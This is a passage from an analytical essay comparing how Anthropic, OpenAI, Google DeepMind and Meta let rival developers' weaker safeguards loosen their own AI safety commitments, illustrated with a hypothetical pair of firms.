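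The amendment procedure also required Anthropic's board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy. The company promised to record each change in the document before acting on it. Because the emergency clause is part of that procedure, an emergency loosening would presumably have needed the same approval and public record.

Anthropic left out several of ARC Evals' conditions. It did not promise to exhaust other avenues, to admit that its own work had become unsafe, or to seek limits on all developers. It relied mainly on a trigger that would be hard to fake.

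In a footnote elsewhere in the 2023 policy, Anthropic took a strict position on ordinary competitors. It measured a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. A model could later move to a lower safety level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but Anthropic would not count information that came from other companies' language models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The fact that someone else's model poses a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Some critics thought the rule was still too lenient, because a weapon design is just as deadly when anyone can find it through a search engine.

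### Anthropic's note on competitors

In version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic replaced the reference to a rogue actor with a note about competitors. The same note appears in version 2.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and Anthropic repeated it word for word in version 2.2 in May 2025.

Anthropic now said it "might decide to lower" the safeguards it required of itself if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and the rival's actions posed a serious risk for the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is the marginal-risk argument, which is again weak when a second dangerous system adds a danger of its own. Anthropic presented the small increase as a consequence of the rival's behaviour and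 did not promise to measure it before lowering its safeguards.

The justification had changed along with the trigger. In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions to help stop a catastrophe, whereas in 2024 it could do so because its own contribution to the risk would hardly matter. The 2024 clause dropped the requirements that the rival be malicious, that the catastrophe be imminent, and that Anthropic's models be useful in preventing it. A commercial developer with poor safeguards was now enough if the danger was serious, and Anthropic could also act on a forecast that the rival was about to pass the threshold.

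Under the note, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. Both duties are weaker than similar ones in the ARC Evals clause. A company using that clause would have to tell particular people plainly that its own work was no longer safe, whereas Anthropic did not specify whom it would tell about the risk. ARC Evals also wanted intensive advocacy before a company made an exception. Anthropic promised to advocate for regulation if it took the measure, by which time it might already have lowered its safeguards. It no longer promised to consult a government first.

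Anthropic kept a fixed baseline for the thresholds themselves. To decide whether a model gave dangerous help with weapons, it compared the model with the resources available online in 2023, so a rival's release could not make the model look less dangerous. But under the note, such a release could reduce the safeguards that Anthropic required for a model it still considered dangerous. This was very similar to treating other developers' risks as an excuse, which the company had refused to do in 2023.

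Models that anyone can download would probably meet this condition most easily. Anthropic warned in its policy that a developer that releases a model's weights may be unable to pass the required misuse tests. If downloadable models were less than a year behind in biological knowledge, as they were in general ability, one would cross Anthropic's threshold within a year of Anthropic's own model, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would still have to judge whether this posed a serious risk to the world, but it might face that question soon and repeatedly, unlike the question of whether a rogue state was about to destroy the world.

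The note is attached to the sentence about policy changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promised to publish the new version before a change took effect and to record any differences in a changelog. Yet the changelog for version 2.0, which describes the changes Anthropic considered most notable, omits the change from a rogue actor to a competitor, so readers could discover it only by comparing the two documents.

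The table shows when Larkspur could depart from its promise to pause if it adopted each clause.

| What happens | METR (as ARC Evals), 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Karnofsky, 2024 | Anthropic, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow is about to build a more capable model than Larkspur's, and nobody knows whether it will be dangerous | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harrow is well behind, but releases a model that helps students make a pathogen, with almost no safeguards | Possibly, after Larkspur exhausts other avenues | No | No | Yes, if the risk to the world is serious |
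| A rogue state's reckless AI work is about to cause a global catastrophe, and Larkspur's models could help to stop it | Possibly, after Larkspur exhausts other avenues | Yes, in consultation with government | Only if the state is close to overtaking Larkspur | Yes, if the state lacks equivalent safeguards |

Karnofsky's wording protects a company's position in the race, so it permits an exception in the first case but not in the second. Anthropic's later note does the reverse. A company could invoke the note even if its rival had no prospect of catching up, whereas the usual objection is that a careful developer would lose the lead. The note instead addresses the complaint that strict safeguards achieve little when the same danger already exists elsewhere.

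### Criticism before 2026

In October 2023, a month after publishing its guide, ARC Evals revised it because readers worried that it would appear to recommend voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one were achievable. The revised text states that voluntary commitments will probably be insufficient and are no substitute for regulation. Regulation matters for the emergency clause because a company that declares its own work unsafe and asks the authorities to restrain everyone can achieve little if the authorities have no power to do so.

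Outside reviewers were kinder about Anthropic's policy as a whole. *Responsible Scaling Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the policy's first version with British government guidance from October 2023. It called the policy "a commendable first step" but found that it fell short of several of the recommended practices.

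Critics on AI safety forums focused more on Anthropic's everyday discretion than on its emergency clauses. In 2024, some complained that the company had let people believe it had firmly promised to pause, when the text did not strictly require it to. Under the first version of its policy, if a model failed a test, Anthropic could conclude after an analysis that the test had been too cautious, write a new one, and resume training. Under the second, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safely below a threshold, and they could approve interim safeguards they believed gave as much protection as the required ones.

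Early tests of dangerous abilities were crude and some would raise false alarms, which is a sensible reason for such discretion. But the discretion makes the emergency clause less important, because a company that can decide its model is below the threshold doesn't need to announce an emergency. Karnofsky later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that his hopes for these policies had never depended on the commitments being ironclad, whereas the forum critics had understood the commitments to be much firmer.

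The most direct criticism of the clause came from METR itself. In his February 2025 talk, Painter reported many questions about what a developer should do if dangerous systems were already widely available, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek's models drew attention. He thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own limits because someone else had done so. He argued that their duties in that situation were still too vague. Nobody had settled what would count as advocating state intervention, how companies should keep the public informed, or whether they should have to explain precisely why the risk had become so high. He suggested that companies might demonstrate the dangerous abilities directly to governments.

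A British government official asked Painter what a company should request if it came to the official's department in such an emergency. Painter declined to name a measure. He wanted governments and the public to decide for themselves, because they might be stricter with the companies than the companies had been with themselves. His worry about industry influence is reasonable, but leaving the measure unnamed also means that a company could satisfy the duty by asking for very little.

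Painter was more worried about dishonesty than about the exception. He wanted to avoid companies pretending to manage the risk after they had stopped. If several companies instead announced that they were breaking limits they wished everyone would keep, he thought governments might know how to respond, because the companies would already have described the rules they wanted. His hope depends on companies being candid, but Anthropic's note let the company decide when to make its admission, to whom, and in how much detail.

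### No public use of either clause

There is no public record of Anthropic invoking either clause. If it had invoked one and followed its own procedures, there should be a record, because the 2023 clause called for a public case and any amendment lowering safeguards should have appeared in a new version of the policy. In the changelog up to version 2.1, Anthropic attributes changes to what it had learned about testing and safeguards, and mentions neither a rogue actor nor a reckless competitor. The changelog is imperfect evidence, because it also doesn't mention that one clause replaced the other.

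Anthropic's conduct supports the same conclusion. When its tests could not rule out dangerous biological help in 2025, it strengthened its safeguards, whereas the note would have allowed it to weaken them. It did loosen one requirement in version 2.2, but it did not mention a rival. Version 2.1 had promised controls against most insider threats, except highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state. Version 2.2 promised protection only against "basic" insider risk, and excluded anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights.

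Anthropic could therefore weaken a safeguard through an ordinary amendment, without declaring an emergency or acknowledging the overall risk from AI. It amended the policy again in February 2026, on a far larger scale, and replaced its commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this amendment as the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem".

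## OpenAI's clauses on rival developers, 2018 and 2025

In 2018, five years before Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI set out its principles in a Charter. OpenAI was then a young non-profit, and its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the Charter, it promised to stop if a careful rival was about to build AGI. This was nearly the reverse of an emergency clause, which lets a developer carry on because a rival is reckless.

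### Yielding to a careful leader

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

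Even careful developers have a reason to cut corners when they are level with each other, because each wants to finish first. The 2018 clause addresses this danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the less enmity the team in second place has, the safer the leader can be. If that enmity is zero, the leader can be completely safe, however small its lead. OpenAI was in effect promising to reduce its own enmity to zero towards a rival it trusted.

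Assistance could also lengthen the careful developer's lead. Suppose Larkspur is one month ahead of Harrow, and a third developer lends Larkspur enough staff and computing power to extend its lead to five months. With the figures from the earlier example, a three-month pause would then lower the total risk instead of raising it.

The Charter has no equivalent promise for a careless leader. OpenAI would presumably keep competing with a company like Harrow. Elsewhere in the Charter, it argued for staying at the frontier because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's effects on society.

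OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it left the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI would judge whether the project shared its values and how close the project was to success. A company confident in its own research may always expect to finish first. OpenAI also did not specify what help it would give, and a formal agreement to stop competing might raise the same antitrust problems as a joint pause. Still, the company later treated the promise as a check on its own commercial interests. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it with a cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

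At least one writer has called on OpenAI to honour the promise by yielding to Anthropic. According to *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, a summary by the news aggregator Feedbagel, the writer argued that Anthropic's safety-focused culture and training methods made it the kind of project the Charter describes. But to meet the Charter's condition, Anthropic would also have to be close to AGI and likely to get there first.

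OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) recounts that OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. Two months later OpenAI published new principles that, by Desmarais' account, do not mention stepping aside. OpenAI wrote instead that it expected to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before "proceeding further", which sounds more like a joint pause than a promise to step aside. But OpenAI had not clearly withdrawn that promise, because the Charter was still on its website in June 2026.

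### Four conditions for weaker safeguards

The second version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), also includes a rule about careless rivals.

The framework has two capability thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is Critical if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and Critical models need them during development too. OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards for Critical models, and promised to halt further development at that level until it had.

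The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasoned that this could raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It could then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in the same area of capability, so a rival's weak biological safeguards would not loosen OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, summarises the four conditions OpenAI must meet to make such an adjustment.

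OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival's action has occurred. This is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 note, which also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold. If Larkspur adopted the clause, it could repeat its student trial with Harrow's released model and hire attackers to test the refusals. It would have much more difficulty examining a model Harrow had built but not released, or learning how well Harrow protected its weights. Yet the clause covers unreleased systems too, although the announcement mentions only released ones. OpenAI set no standard of proof and did not require an outsider to check its finding.

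Before weakening its safeguards, OpenAI must judge that doing so would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's note, by contrast, assumed that its own contribution would be small. The assessment matters most when the two models differ in ability, because the High level covers models that barely qualify as well as those that are nearly Critical.

Suppose that Harrow's unprotected model would enable 10 people to make a pathogen. Without safeguards, Larkspur's stronger model would enable those 10 and another 20, but its current safeguards stop them all. If Larkspur weakened its safeguards so that they stopped only half of the attempts, it would still be more protective than Harrow. But the number of people able to make a pathogen would double from 10 to 20, because half of the other 20 would now succeed. OpenAI's condition should rule this out, though the company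 did not say how large an increase counts as meaningful.

OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. The ARC Evals clause did not require a public acknowledgment, but it required a harsher admission, since OpenAI would only be claiming that the change did little harm. OpenAI did not promise to name the rival, give notice before the change took effect, consult a government, or press for regulation.

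OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. If the rival improved its safeguards, OpenAI would presumably have to improve its own. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, nearly any precaution would be enough. Safeguards are also hard to compare when they differ in kind. For example, one company's models may refuse dangerous requests more often, while the other company protects its model weights better. The comparison is even harder if each company thinks the other is the careless one.

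OpenAI did not explain how the clause affects the promised halt at the Critical level. It lists the halt among its safeguard guidelines, and the clause covers Critical systems, so one could read the clause as permission to resume. Goldman and Kahn reported in Fortune (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025) that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would still have to meet all four conditions. That should be difficult for a model that might escape human control, because a second such model would add its own danger.

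The clause doesn't let Larkspur weaken its safeguards merely because Harrow is about to overtake it. If Harrow is well behind but releases a model that helps students make a pathogen, Larkspur may weaken its biological safeguards if it meets the conditions. Anthropic's note is similar to OpenAI's clause in this respect, and neither directly addresses the fear of losing the lead.

### The baseline review

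OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Before a release, its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI lists four things for the group to consider: the model's abilities, how they could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. To assess the baseline risk, the group reviews models in use elsewhere that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence about their safeguards.

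Suppose Larkspur's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to get help with a pathogen, and its safety group decides that this is not enough to launch its model. After Harrow releases a model, the group might decide that 90% is enough, because the people who get through could have used Harrow's model anyway. Larkspur could then launch a model it would otherwise have held back, and it would have no adjustment to announce because it would not have weakened a safeguard or changed a written requirement.

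| | Competitor clause | Baseline review |
|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Weaker required safeguards in one area | A judgement that the planned safeguards are sufficient |
| Which rival systems count | Built or released | In use |
| Evidence about the rival | Rigorous confirmation | A review, with public evidence about safeguards |
| Overall risk | Must not meaningfully rise | No separate condition |
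| Comparison with the rival's safeguards | OpenAI's must be more protective | No condition |
| Public notice that rivals affected the decision | Required | Not specifically required |

OpenAI promises public notice only when it lowers a requirement. But a company rarely needs to lower a requirement as flexible as "sufficiently minimize", because it can interpret the words more generously.

Documents promised elsewhere in the framework might still reveal that a rival's model influenced the decision, though OpenAI does not promise to point this out. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for the decision and describe the safeguards on any model above the High threshold, but it may shorten or redact these accounts to protect safety or intellectual property. Inside the company, OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results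 and the recommendation.

The two passages can be read more generously as parts of one process, in which the group collects evidence about rivals during its review and any relaxation that follows has to satisfy the clause. That would explain the conditions, which have little purpose if OpenAI can avoid them so easily. But OpenAI doesn't require this process, and the chief executive and other leaders who would benefit from the looser reading also have the most power over which reading is followed. They appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse those decisions, but only if it looks into them.

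A rival's release can only affect how much protection OpenAI thinks a High model needs. It does not change the biological threshold, because the threshold's 2021 baseline is fixed.

### OpenAI's case and its critics

In a list of changes at the end of the framework, OpenAI presents the clause as a clarification of its "focus on marginal risk" and as part of an effort to reinforce responsible practices across the industry. Strict limits on OpenAI's model can hinder useful research, because the same biological knowledge can help a terrorist or a researcher working on a cure. OpenAI also expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from the areas in which it tracks danger. If another company has already made the dangerous help available, those limits may frustrate many scientists while stopping few attackers.

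The clause might also discourage carelessness. A company that skimps on safeguards hopes to gain customers from stricter rivals, and it would gain fewer if those rivals could respond. OpenAI's public acknowledgement would draw attention to the careless company. However, both effects depend on that company caring about customers or its reputation, and a group that gives its model away may care about neither.

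Goldman and Kahn quoted the announcement's statement that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, but not the conditions that follow. The best-known critics saw the clause as a sign of wider decline. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signalling that nothing it promised about safety was "carved in stone". He believed competitive pressure governed its decisions.

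Neither man's quoted remarks address the conditions. OpenAI did anticipate the objection, since it says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. That condition limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but the limit depends on the most careless developer that qualifies. If several companies adopted the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards to just above that developer's level, and each could truthfully say it had kept its promise. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent this, and each company would assess that risk itself.

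Some readers accepted the idea but wanted stricter conditions. They suggested that OpenAI should name the rival and explain what it had done wrong. They also wanted a trusted outsider to confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the rival's, and that its safeguards included all of the rival's and more. The capability check would prevent the outcome in the pathogen example, where a stronger model with better safeguards still doubled the danger. The safeguard check would settle most arguments about which company was more protective, but it would also make the clause much harder to use, since two companies rarely build their safeguards in the same way.

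Former employees do not seem to have focused on this clause. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, complained on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he cited its decision to stop requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further for a particular purpose. According to Goldman and Kahn, he was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

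Other critics doubted that the ordinary requirements were firm enough for an exception to matter. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses. The title's claim seems too strong for the promised halt at the Critical level, if the text is read literally. It fits the rules for High models better, because the chief executive can accept the remaining risk.

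### The clause since April 2025

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. Its own rules would have required a public announcement, and it has made none. The baseline review could have influenced decisions without a specific notice, so the lack of an announcement is no evidence about whether it did. OpenAI became stricter in at least its most visible decisions of 2026, and it paused some training while it improved its security.

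The clause also seems to have survived so far. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, it said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside the company. The published plans cover stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards and tighter security, but not the future of the competitor clause.

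In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks, and it set out the required safeguards in the announcement itself. It was still using the same rating in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. By the middle of that month, OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement for the April 2025 version. If a rival now released a model with similar hacking abilities and few safeguards, OpenAI could still invoke the old clause.

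A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, may limit what the company could do. It explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It contains no competitor clause. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures have reduced that risk. The new framework also covers smaller disasters than the older one, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

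Rivals could still influence OpenAI's judgement of what is acceptable, because its sources for assessing risk include market analyses and "insights from other deployed models". OpenAI does not say, however, that a rival's carelessness can justify weaker safeguards. It also promises to publish any material change to the document and the reasons for it within 30 days, which would make it harder to add a competitor clause unnoticed.

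The Preparedness Framework remains in effect alongside the new framework. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company has not explained what would happen if the older framework's clause allowed weaker safeguards but the remaining risk was too high under the newer one. The newer framework would presumably prevail, because it describes how OpenAI complies with the law and makes no exception for what competitors do.

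## Conditions built into the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta take their rivals' behaviour into account in the ordinary tests that a model must pass. A company with such tests can decide that weaker safeguards are enough without declaring an emergency, amending its framework or announcing an exception. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to announce publicly that it was using its competitor clause.

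### Google DeepMind's advice to the whole industry

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good". It argues that some safeguards lose much of their value unless every developer applies them to models with the same dangerous abilities, and that Google DeepMind's own use of them would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

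In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That wording could have let the company decline to adopt any of the protocols, including testing, because rivals were careless. Version 3.1 omits the sentence, and its change log, which covers only the latest revision in any detail, does not mention the deletion.

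Two of the tests in version 3.1 still depend partly on rivals, so the deletion matters less than it seems to. One of these tests concerns theft. For each capability threshold, Google DeepMind recommends a security level from a scale by RAND, a US research organisation, with higher levels for more capable attackers. It recommends level 2 for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 4 for a model that could do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost, but stresses that the whole field must adopt this level.

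Google DeepMind may adjust a recommended security level if its model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It can also accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI's clause is stricter because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless rival, while Google DeepMind only has to match other developers and does not specify which ones.

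The other test concerns misuse after release. The company weighs how well its safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that one more release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. A rival's release can therefore make the planned safeguards count as sufficient, as in OpenAI's baseline review.

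Google DeepMind sensibly leaves rivals out of the equivalent list for models that might automate AI research or undermine human control, because a second such model adds its own danger. But the comparison with other developers' security still applies to these models.

### When the condition would fail

Google DeepMind does not define "relevant organizations" or "similar levels". Read literally, its condition for effective protection has never been met. Several signatories of the Seoul commitments failed to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues noted that the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published one. Yet Google DeepMind made its recommendations stricter in April 2026, so it evidently did not treat every gap elsewhere in the industry as a reason to relax. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of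 the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that earlier versions had recommended level 2 for the misuse thresholds without the extra measures.

The provision for adjusting security levels is narrower: it applies only when a rival model is publicly available, about as capable, and less secure. Harrow's new model would probably allow Larkspur to lower its security, but a much weaker model from a developer with no framework would not.

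Whether that would be wise depends on how Harrow released the model. Google DeepMind's wording covers both models that anyone can download and models that the public can use while the weights stay secret. If anyone can download Harrow's model, a thief does not need Larkspur's copy, and Larkspur's security prevents very little. But suppose Harrow sells access over the internet and keeps the weights on badly protected servers, with a 30% chance of theft in a year. If Larkspur is equally careless and the two risks are independent, thieves have a 51% chance of getting at least one of the models. If Larkspur's stronger security cuts its own risk to 5%, the combined chance falls to 33.5%, so its precautions are still worth having even though Harrow has not matched them.

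The condition is hardest to check for the models that most need level 4. If a model automates AI research, the company might use it only internally, where competitors cannot test it or see how well the company guards it.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta (2025) put the comparison with rivals into the thresholds themselves. The company first listed catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. It then described threat scenarios that could lead to them, and rated each model by how much it would help someone carry out a scenario:

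| Level | What the model does | Meta's response in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development |
| High | Gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release |
| Moderate | Gives no significant help | Release |

A model reached the Critical level if a scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

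If Larkspur adopted this test, it might run a trial with two groups of 20 students. Both groups can use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, and the second group also has Larkspur's new model. Two students in the first group produce a workable plan for a pathogen, compared with 12 in the second. No other model gives this much help, so Larkspur rates its model Critical and stops development.

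Harrow then releases an equally capable model with almost no safeguards. The scenario could now occur without Larkspur's model, because the students could use Harrow's instead. Larkspur's model is therefore no longer Critical.

Meta measured uplift, the help a model gives, against a control group with access to existing AI models. If Larkspur repeats its trial, the control group can use Harrow's model, and 12 of its members succeed too, as many as with Larkspur's model. The measured uplift is zero, so Larkspur can rate its model Moderate and release it, whereas a High rating would still have prevented release. The model is as dangerous as it was when development stopped, but Larkspur can release it without anyone breaking or rewriting a rule.

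Once both models are available, Harrow could use the same reasoning, and neither model would then be Critical. In the same way, each resident in the burglary example could point to the other's unlocked door.

Other parts of Meta's 2025 text had similar effects. Meta included only "net new" outcomes, which nobody could already bring about with existing tools, and said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. If a rival released a model that made one of these outcomes possible, Meta could therefore remove it from the framework. The glossary also limited the framework to models that exceeded the abilities of the most advanced ones, although the introduction included models that matched them.

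Meta did not exclude its own earlier models from the comparison either. Suppose Larkspur releases five models, and each allows two more of the 20 students to succeed than the one before. The number of successful students rises from 2 to 12, but if each model is compared only with its predecessor, no trial shows an uplift of more than two. Google DeepMind avoids this problem in its example of a comparable public model by specifying that the model must come from another company.

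Meta left the final assessment of uplift to experts and senior managers, who could have refused to rate a dangerous model Moderate on such grounds. The test also had the advantage of restricting a developer most heavily when its model was the only one with a dangerous ability, which is when its restraint mattered most. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta one of the four highest scores for its commitment to halt development, but criticised it for defining risk relative to existing capabilities instead of absolute harm.

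### What Meta changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced this text with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in which "uniquely enable" is no longer the main test. A model is now High if its release could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that the model is a material factor in the outcome. Meta also redefined a net new outcome as one that nobody could bring about using existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a rival's model can no longer remove a danger from the list.

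Under the new text, Larkspur's model would probably still be High after Harrow's release, and Larkspur would need safeguards that reduced the risk to Moderate before releasing it. This is uncertain because a company could argue that its model is no longer a material factor when an equally good one is freely available, and Meta still defines uplift studies by comparison with existing AI models.

The old test also remains in one part of the Critical level. A model is Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk. A rival's release could move a model in the second group down to High. Meta could then continue development without meeting the conditions for Critical models, though it would still need safeguards before release.

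Meta also replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the Critical level, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the High level. These changes are less of a retreat in practice than they look, because the 2025 text also allowed work to resume once Meta had found adequate mitigations. Meta recorded them in a public log, as well as the move away from "uniquely enable", but the log omitted the new definition of net new outcomes.

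Meta also added some requirements that do not depend on what rivals do. For example, it would expect a model above the Moderate level to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks to get around its refusals. The second figure is low, and Meta may revise both.

The table compares how Harrow's release could affect Larkspur under each text.

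| | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Larkspur's model fall below a threshold it had crossed? | No, for misuse | Yes | Possibly, from Critical to High |
| Could Larkspur release it with weaker safeguards? | Yes, if it judges the added risk acceptable | Yes, if measured uplift disappears | Probably not |
| Must Larkspur announce that a rival affected the decision? | No | No | No, but it must publish a report on the model |

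### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Stelling and colleagues named only OpenAI and Anthropic when they discussed clauses that let companies judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. They reported no such clause at xAI, Microsoft or Amazon, but this is weak evidence that those companies have none, because the passage is about whether companies justify their choice of safeguards and is not a full list of such clauses.

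xAI may not need a clause. According to Stelling and colleagues, it promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable", and the company could call a risk justifiable because a rival had already created it.

Microsoft's promise to pause until its safeguards match the risk sounds firmer, but Stelling and colleagues gave it no more than 25% for a clear and binding commitment to halt.

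Amazon also scored 25% or less. Its commitment covers only release, so it would not need an exception to keep developing a model while a rival caught up.

### A lower standard without an announcement

The case for these designs is strongest when a safeguard is expensive and a rival's carelessness has made it nearly useless. Google DeepMind warns that the highest security levels may substantially hinder innovation. If anyone can download Harrow's weights for free, Larkspur might do more good by spending the money for such security on defences against the pathogen instead.

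Treating safeguards as recommendations for everyone could also help establish a common standard. Each company might pay for level 4 security if it knew the others would too, and a regulator could then require it of all of them without putting any at a competitive disadvantage. But if every company waits for the others, none will adopt it. The outcome may depend on whether one large developer is willing to go first, and a company that makes its safeguards conditional gives its rivals less reason to believe it will go first.

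The main objection is that the public may never learn that a company has lowered its safety standard. If Larkspur used Google DeepMind's approach, outsiders would see only an ordinary product launch. Even employees who knew about the decision would find it hard to object, because the company would have followed its own rules.

Google DeepMind's other promises do little to fill this gap. For a model above one of its main thresholds, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body reviews it. The company may cite the weak safeguards on other public models in the safety case, which it does not promise to publish. It aims to inform governments when such a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but it could conclude that there is nothing to report if it has decided that a rival's release makes the added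 risk small. The post from the Centre for the Governance of AI criticises the framework for leaving unclear who can block a release and when the company will consult outsiders. Version 3.1 was the first version that Google DeepMind published without a press release.

Meta now promises a report with each frontier release that justifies the model's risk rating and gives test results for comparable models, including those of other companies. A careful reader might notice that Meta had rated two similar models differently and work out why. But Meta can redact the reports, and it does not promise to say when a rival's model affected the rating.

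A lower standard can also outlast the reason for it. Harrow might withdraw its model after an attack, or repair the safeguards. Larkspur could then restore the filters it had weakened within days if it ran its model on its own servers, but if it had published the weights, as Meta has often done with its models, it could not get them back.

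## Anthropic's 2026 policy: a pause that depends on competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions required strong safeguards for dangerous models, with an exception if a rival was reckless. Version 3.0 makes rivals' position a condition of the duty to delay. Anthropic must delay a model only if the model can greatly speed up research and Anthropic's rivals are either far behind or have strong safeguards of their own.

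Anthropic gave the selection-effect objection as its reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful work on safety. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His quoted argument would apply even if those competitors were careful, whereas the policy's argument assumes that their safeguards are weak.

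Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board unanimously approved the rewrite, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report.

### From requirements to recommendations

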